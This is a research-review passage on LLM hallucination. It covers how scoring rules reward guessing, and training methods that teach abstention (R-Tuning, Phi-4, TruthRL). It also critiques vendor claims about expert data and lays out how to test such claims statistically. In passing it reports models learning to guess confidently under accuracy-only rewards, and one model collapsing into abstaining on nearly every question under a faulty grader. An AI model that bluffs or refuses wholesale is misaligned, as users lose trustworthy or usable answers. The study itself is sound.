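More data reduced hallucination only up to a point. Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% with a quarter of the pairs and 1.2% with half of them, and using the full set did not lower it further. No subject experts took part in the labelling. Experts might be most useful in specialist fields, where GPT-4o-mini is more likely to mistake a false answer for a true one, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not test this.

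## Examples and rewards that teach a model to say it does not know

If training and tests reward guessing, a model will keep guessing even when experts write its training data or it is trained on more data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. Later experiments found that giving abstentions a different reward from wrong answers can cut a model's wrong answers by more than half, mainly because the model abstains instead.

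### Why guessing pays

Some false statements would appear even if the pre-training text contained no errors. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen it, or has seen it only once, can't work it out. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues extend a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and prove that, approximately,

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

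If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This minimum assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Alignment training can bring the rate below this minimum by teaching the model to abstain more often than those frequencies would predict.

Most benchmarks discourage a model from saying it does not know, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Developers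 use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so they may select for guessing without intending to.

The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2 by mistake.)

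Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that each question state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks do this, not only special tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when the stated penalty makes guessing worthwhile and abstain when it doesn't.

### Testing the argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

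| Model | Ordinary: right / wrong / abstained | With safeguard: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The safeguard improved every model's score when the scoring included a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

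The researchers then stated the penalty in the question. The models abstained more as it rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The rule for when to answer works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. These models were badly overconfident, and changing how a test is scored doesn't correct that by itself.

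Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all hallucinations by always saying "I don't know". In principle, this answers the objection, suggested by the title of *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), that no scoring rule can solve the problem. Such a model would be useless, however, so the practical question is how much coverage a developer must give up. Unanswerable questions, such as those about birthdays that are not publicly listed, will keep accuracy below 100% even with search tools and larger models.

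A more serious difficulty is that benchmarks don't train models. OpenAI accepts in its web article about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that scores influence developers' choices, and the SimpleQA experiment shows only which choice each score would favour. Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained much more than its earlier o4-mini and made far fewer errors, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

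Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that dividing answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers. Their argument is also only about when a model should answer, and doesn't rule out that better data could make more answers right.

### Training examples that say "I don't know"

Researchers were already teaching models to abstain by changing the training answers. The usual method has three steps:

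1. Ask the model each training question several times and compare its answers with a reference.
2. Keep the correct answer as the target where the model can produce it, and use "I don't know" where it can't.
3. Fine-tune the model on both kinds of example together.

An expert can't choose these targets by reading the questions, because the right target depends on what the model has already learned.

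*R-Tuning* (2023) helped to establish this approach, using models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds an expression of certainty or uncertainty. A variant replaces the answer with a refusal, and models trained this way refused nearly all questions in sets of unanswerable questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) explains why such training should carry over to new questions. A model tends to respond to an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer its training examples gave for other unfamiliar questions, so it abstains if those answers were "I don't know".

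Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, partly on examples of declining to answer. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model almost never responded that it did not know an answer without these examples. For instance, when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer. The developers took trivia questions from sources such as the TriviaQA dataset and ran the model several times on each to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal and an impossible version of each question. It could, for example, replace Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood in "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?"

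For SFT, the developers used the correct answer as the target if the model was usually right, and a refusal if it was usually wrong or the question was impossible. For DPO, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. Many questions would produce both preference pairs. The DPO examples used only the first five tokens of each response, since these often determine whether the model answers or refuses.

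The first round of DPO had 3,000 pairs for hallucination and safety combined, about 1% of the total. The second had 43,842, about 5%. There were therefore fewer pairs about abstention alone, and a language model, not subject experts, wrote them.

Phi-4 attempted fewer SimpleQA questions as post-training went on, which the developers wanted because it could rarely answer them correctly. Its F-score also fell, from 3.7 after SFT to 3.0 at the end. The report explains this with a hypothetical model that at first gets 6% of questions right and 94% wrong, and later gets 3% right, gets 3% wrong and declines to answer 94%. Its F-score would fall from 6% to about 5.7%, although it would give 91 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Even after post-training, Phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible but made-up name.

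### When rewards remove abstention

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks usually rewards only right answers, so it has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four open models trained on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% before training to 8% after.

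To counter this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number needed to solve them. They replaced 10% of the 40,007 training problems with these. The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. A program checked for an exact match with the right answer or with "I don't know."

The table compares standard training with training on the 10% mixture. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. For solvable problems, the published accuracy doesn't separate errors from abstentions.

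| Test and outcome (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard | With 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, standard | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics (UMWP): abstained / wrong | 8 / 92 | 85 / 15 | 0 / 100 | 79 / 21 |
| Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware): abstained / wrong | 9 / 91 | 99 / 1 | 1 / 99 | 70 / 30 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K): right / wrong or abstained | 90 / 10 | 85 / 15 | 83 / 17 | 79 / 21 |
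| Competition problems (AMC 23): right / wrong or abstained | 57 / 43 | 50 / 50 | 15 / 85 | 12 / 88 |

Replacing a small share of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored abstention with a modest loss of accuracy, but the share needed varied by model. Replacing 1% did little for any of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still refused only 4% of UMWP problems after 10% of the training problems were replaced, and it needed 30%. Replacing 50% lowered average accuracy on solvable problems by about 10 points for two of the models.

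Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also made them refuse unanswerable factual questions. The results don't establish this, because all five tests with answerable questions were about mathematics or closely related problems. A model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also have refused many answerable ones.

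The reward doesn't discourage every kind of guess, either. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0. Refusing pays only when

P(problem is unanswerable) > P(problem is solvable and the answer is right)

so a model that is sure a problem has a solution should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right. Unanswerable problems teach a model to notice missing information, which is different from noticing that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

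### Giving abstention its own reward

A reward with three values deals with this more directly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers. A reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. If abstentions get 0 instead, the average is −0.75, the abstention's advantage is about +1.7,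 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is +0.25 and the abstention's advantage is about −0.3. The model therefore learns to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and to answer when the reverse is true.

The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages that may help answer them. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as percentages of all questions. For the R-Tuning comparison, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target if none was right.

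| Training | From memory: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, two values | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, three values | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

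When the model answered from memory, the three-value reward cut wrong answers by about 33 percentage points and barely changed the number of right ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. Compared with the two-value reward, it led to about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. When the model had documents to consult, it also gave more right answers than before training.

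When answering from memory, the R-Tuning model abstained almost as often but lost many more right answers. It also generalized badly. On GSM8K, a test unlike its training data, it abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%. The model trained with three values solved 85%, got 13% wrong and abstained on 3%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. On CRAG with documents provided, the results changed in the direction this rule predicts.

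| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers call a reward of 0 for abstaining the best setting, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong answers, scores responses the same way as that reward. If the measure gave half a point for each abstention, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 compared with 49.2. A developer has to choose the reward according to how much harm a wrong answer does.

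Ordinary DPO, with refusals preferred on questions the model never got right, had much less effect. On CRAG with documents, 43.7% of answers were still wrong, about the same as before training. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the share of wrong answers to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. What a model can answer changes during training, which may be why fixed pairs work less well than new answers scored at each step. Adding a fixed list of unknown questions to the three-value reward didn't help.

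Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. If every answer in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group about when to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for models that search the web, which sets a separate reward for refusing each question. The reward is higher for questions that an earlier version of the model was less likely to get right, and it falls if the model begins to refuse too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

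### Automatic checks and the need for experts

None of these methods needed experts to write the training answers. GPT-4o wrote Phi-4's refusals, o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and in reinforcement learning the models wrote their own answers.

However, the quality of the automatic check mattered a great deal. When Wei, Yang and colleagues used a simple rule-based check instead of a language model to grade answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and if this happens often enough, abstaining becomes the safest choice. The exact-match check in the mathematics experiment did not cause this problem, probably because a number can be written in fewer ways than a factual answer. The language-model grader did grading that might otherwise have required people, but it still needed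 a reference answer for each question.

Shi and colleagues thought checking the unanswerable problems required specialist knowledge, because crowd workers couldn't reliably tell whether an olympiad problem had lost something essential. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed 300 examples from each of two language models. They judged 87% of o3-mini's problems to be properly unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, and chose o3-mini to write the training set. The two reviewers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.52). The training worked even though roughly one in eight of the problems was probably faulty.

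Trivia and competition mathematics come with answer keys, but many specialist fields don't. A hospital that wanted a model to abstain when it doesn't know a drug interaction would still need pharmacists to write or check the reference answers. The hospital could use those answers to score the model's own attempts, rather than as text for it to imitate, so that the model would learn to abstain instead of guessing when it doesn't know.

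## How to test a claim that expert data reduced hallucination

Companies that sell human data often advertise large gains in accuracy, but they rarely publish a comparison that could show whether their data caused the gains. A fair test would separate the effects of who wrote the data, how much of it there is and whether the model already knows the facts in it. It would also need about 1,350 test questions per model to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%.

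### Where the advertised figures come from

*5k+ RLHF Interactions* is a case study by Turing, a data company, about its work for an unnamed American AI developer. Turing's staff wrote test questions about data analysis and judged answers from two versions of the client's model in more than 5,000 interactions. In the title, Turing credits this work with contributing to a "200% LLM accuracy uplift", but in a panel on the same page it gives the improvement as "2x". A 200% increase would mean that accuracy tripled, which is possible only if it started at 33% or lower, whereas it could have doubled from as high as 50%. Turing gives no starting accuracy, final score or description of the test, and no result for a model trained without the feedback. It also describes the project as one of several initiatives that together produced the gain, so the 5,000 interactions may account for only a small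 part of it.

The test might also have been compromised. Turing's data scientists kept only reference answers on which they fully agreed, which is good practice, but developers also judged the model's outputs against reference answers during the feedback phase. If the final test used the same questions, the model had in effect practised on them. A well-known client wouldn't make such a claim more reliable, because Lambert reports that some data vendors have listed companies as customers without having worked with them.

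Firstsource's *GenAI answers users can trust* at least includes a baseline. The company reports that a medical model's "clinical plausibility" rose from 61% to 83.7% after medical specialists ranked its answers. The figures can't show whether the specialists' knowledge mattered without a second model trained on rankings by non-specialists. Plausibility is also a poor measure of accuracy, because hallucinations are often plausible.

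Another vendor, Claru, cites real research but describes it incorrectly. Its *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models* states that experts need to label only 6–7% as many preference pairs as a crowd would, and cites RLTHF. In that paper, Xu and colleagues used existing labels from public datasets. They didn't compare experts with a crowd or measure hallucination.

The 6% is also a share of the full dataset. Xu and colleagues ran their method on a random quarter of the data, so people labelled about 24% of the pairs in that quarter. A reward model then labelled the full dataset. A buyer who only replaced 10,000 crowd labels with 600 expert labels would not be repeating the experiment.

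### What OpenAI compared when it reported 40%

A widespread claim is that human feedback cut GPT-4's factual errors by 40%. For example, a source check in Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* quotes a version of it. The figure seems to come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, which reports that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. Both models had been trained with human feedback, and GPT-4 was also a new base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

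The 40% is a relative increase in accuracy, not a reduction in errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the difference as 19 percentage points. If both figures describe the same result, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, so errors fell from 52.5% to 33.5%, a reduction of 36%. The 36% would be close to 40% only because GPT-3.5's accuracy was near 50%. An increase in accuracy from 10% to 14% would also be a 40% relative increase, but it would reduce errors by only about 4%.

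OpenAI did compare GPT-4's scores on TruthfulQA before and after training on human feedback. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after this training. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* may be referring to this result when it says the method doubled accuracy on adversarial questions. This comparison is better evidence than the 40% figure, but OpenAI had not checked whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions. The same training also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

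There is also little sign that subject experts were responsible for the reduction in hallucination. OpenAI writes in its document on GPT-4's safety that it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, together with labelled comparisons. It used GPT-4 to generate training data for reducing unsupported statements about a given text. More than 50 experts tested the model for risks, and OpenAI used some of their findings as training data, for instance to teach the model to refuse requests about dangerous chemicals.

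An outside test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reports that the news-rating company NewsGuard found GPT-4 more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted to. Writing a false story on request is different from making an error unprompted, so both results could be right.

### An experiment with eight training sets

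The tester trains the same base model separately on eight datasets, one for each combination of three choices. Experts or non-experts write the answers, the dataset has 1,000 or 100,000 examples, and the answers contain either whatever the writers included or only claims that the base model learned in pretraining.

The preparation could go as follows:

1. Experts and non-experts answer the same prompts, with the same target length. The small sets use a random 1,000 of the prompts.
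2. The tester asks the base model about each claim, as Becker and colleagues did, and deletes the unknown claims to make the knowledge-aligned version.
3. From the ordinary version of each answer, the tester deletes the same number of claims at random, so that both versions have about the same length.
4. If too little remains of any answer, the tester drops that prompt from all the sets.
5. The tester adds the same share of refusal examples to every set.

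The following error rates are invented to show how the results might look.

| Writers and size | Ordinary answers | Only claims the base model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, 1,000 | 10% | 7% |
| Non-experts, 100,000 | 10% | 7% |
| Experts, 1,000 | 11% | 7% |
| Experts, 100,000 | 11% | 7% |

A seller could truthfully report that 1,000 expert examples led to 30% fewer errors than 100,000 crowd examples, by comparing the 7% in the third row with the 10% in the second. But the experts and the smaller size contributed nothing. To find the effect of authorship, the tester averages over the other two factors:

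effect of experts = average of the four expert rates − average of the four non-expert rates = 9% − 8.5% = +0.5 points

The same calculation gives zero for size and −3.5 points for using only known claims. It also matters whether one factor changes the effect of another. Here, using experts makes the model slightly worse with ordinary answers and makes no difference with knowledge-aligned ones. This might happen if experts include more facts that the model lacks.

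Experts may also make fewer mistakes than other writers, and in this design any such difference is part of the effect of authorship. A ninth set, in which experts correct the non-experts' answers without adding facts, would show how much correctness contributes to that effect. Hegselmann and colleagues did a similar controlled correction of patient summaries.

A larger training set also means more updates, so the tester should use separate development questions to decide when to stop training each model, and should report the number of updates.

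A researcher could test a claim about preference labels without collecting new ones. In MultiPref, the dataset that Jha analysed, experts and crowd workers judged the same pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), they also recorded separately which answer was more truthful. The researcher could train one model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd's, with identical prompts and answers, then measure how often each hallucinates. The dataset is too small to test the effect of 100,000 labels.

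### What each missing control would allow

| What the tester fails to control | What a seller could report | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large fall in errors after buying expert data | The new base model knows more |
| Prompts | Expert answers work better than crowd answers | The expert set covers more of the tested topics |
| Answer length | A higher share of true claims | The model writes less and omits the riskier claims |
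| Share of refusals | Far fewer false answers | The model declines many questions it could answer |
| Fit to the model's knowledge | Experts reduce hallucination | The filter removed facts the model didn't know |
| Random subset of the same size | 1,000 selected examples match 100,000 | Any 1,000 examples would have done as well |
| Number of training runs | The best result achieved | One run was lucky |
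| Blind grading | Graders find the new model more accurate | The graders expected an improvement |

Becker and colleagues' controlled experiment showed that models can refuse at different rates even when their training data contain equal shares of refusals. The tester should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and for long answers also the number of supported claims.

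Graders should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. The people who wrote the training data shouldn't be graders, because they may favour answers that resemble their own.

### How many questions and training runs

Suppose the old model gives a false answer to 10% of questions and the new one to 7%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none (the significance level). With a separate random sample of questions for each model, the number needed per model is

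n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

n = 7.85 · (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 questions per model. With 100 questions per model, a test would reliably detect a fall from 14% only if the new rate were about 3% or lower.

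A small test can also exaggerate the effects it finds. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one system to another. A sample of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. When it does, the measured preference tends to be larger than the real one, because a smaller measured preference wouldn't have reached significance. Vendors who publish only their successes would therefore tend to overstate them, even if they reported every number honestly.

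*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that a test can need fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Some questions are hard for both models, and comparing the results question by question removes much of that shared variation. In the example above, about 685 shared questions are enough if the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5. For right-or-wrong grades, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

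The questions must also be independent. Miller found that the uncertainty in one reading test tripled after accounting for many questions being about the same passage. Claims within one biography have the same problem. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 biographies with 30 claims each provide about as much information as 7,700 independent claims, not 30,000.

The formula also assumes perfect grading. Suppose a judge misses 20% of false answers and wrongly marks 5% of good ones as false. Real error rates of 10% and 7% would then appear as 12.5% and 10.25%. The smaller gap would take about 3,100 questions per model to detect. Eight models with three training runs each, tested on 1,350 questions, would produce 32,400 answers. Having experts grade them all at five minutes each and $250 an hour, the expert rate reported in *Multimodal RewardBench*, would cost $675,000. A cheaper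 approach is to have an automatic judge grade all the answers and experts grade a random sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

Adding test questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data can differ because the examples came in a different order. If error rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 2.8 points from this source alone, nearly as large as the 3-point improvement. Five runs per training set would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. In the eight-set design, every run counts toward the estimate of authorship's average effect, so three runs per set give twelve expert and twelve non-expert models and a margin of about 0.8 points.

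The tester should also decide in advance which comparison matters. Eight sets allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and even if there were no real differences, we would expect one or two to appear significant. *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

### Equal size and equal cost

Comparing 1,000 expert labels with 1,000 crowd labels shows which are better per label. A buyer also needs to know which are better for the same money, so the tester needs the price of a usable label of each kind.

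Crowd prices depend heavily on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling TikTok comments for hate speech cost $0.083 per label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 for an example labelled by three crowd workers. Trained annotators cost Liu and colleagues an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair and spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each.

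The quoted price can be misleading if the buyer has to discard many labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and carefully recruited students cost $68.75. After the researchers excluded unreliable crowd workers, whom they still had to pay, the crowd's price rose to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. But the crowd was cheaper per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 compared with $85.13. This measure appears to include correct labels from the excluded workers, which a buyer couldn't have identified without already knowing the answers.

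Expert prices are harder to document. Claru's *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains* gives a price of $100 per label, or $60,000 for 600, and cites RLTHF in the text, but a footnote on the same page says the figures don't come from that paper. They match an estimate in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* for 600 training examples about database queries. Zhu and Kang assumed the $100 price and said their estimates might be off by a factor of ten.

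The $250 hourly rate is a firmer starting point. At that rate, $100 buys 24 minutes of an expert's time. The hate-speech study used a rate of £9 an hour, or about $12, for crowd workers. The table shows how many labels $100,000 would buy, leaving out platform fees and discarded labels.

| Labeller | Time per label | Price per label | Labels for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24 minutes | $100 | 1,000 |
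| Expert | 5 minutes | $20.83 | 4,800 |
| Crowd worker | 24 minutes | $4.80 | about 20,800 |
| Crowd worker | 5 minutes | $1.00 | about 100,000 |

The first and last rows cost the same, so a buyer can fairly compare 1,000 expert labels with 100,000 crowd labels. But the experts have almost five times as long for each label. With equal time per label, the same money buys about 21 crowd labels for every expert label. Liu and colleagues' annotators produced much better labels when they had to check facts, so a tester should include crowd workers who have the same time and tools as the experts.

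The results at equal size and equal cost could easily differ. Suppose 1,000 expert labels lead to an error rate of 8% and 1,000 crowd labels to 9%, but 20,800 crowd labels, which cost the same as the expert set, bring it down to 7.5%. An expert label would then be better than a crowd label but worse value for money. Testing several budgets would show whether the advantage changes as spending grows.

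Claru argues that experts can compete on price because they need only 6–7% as many labels, but its own prices don't support this. At $0.02 to $0.09 each, 10,000 crowd labels cost $200 to $900, while 600 to 700 expert labels at $50 to $120 each cost $30,000 to $84,000. Even if the 6–7% figure were right, the experts would cost at least 33 times as much. The argument therefore depends on savings from avoiding faulty reward models, each of which Claru estimates wastes $50,000 to $200,000 in computing costs. A buyer could check those savings by recording the cost of any retraining in both arms of the experiment.
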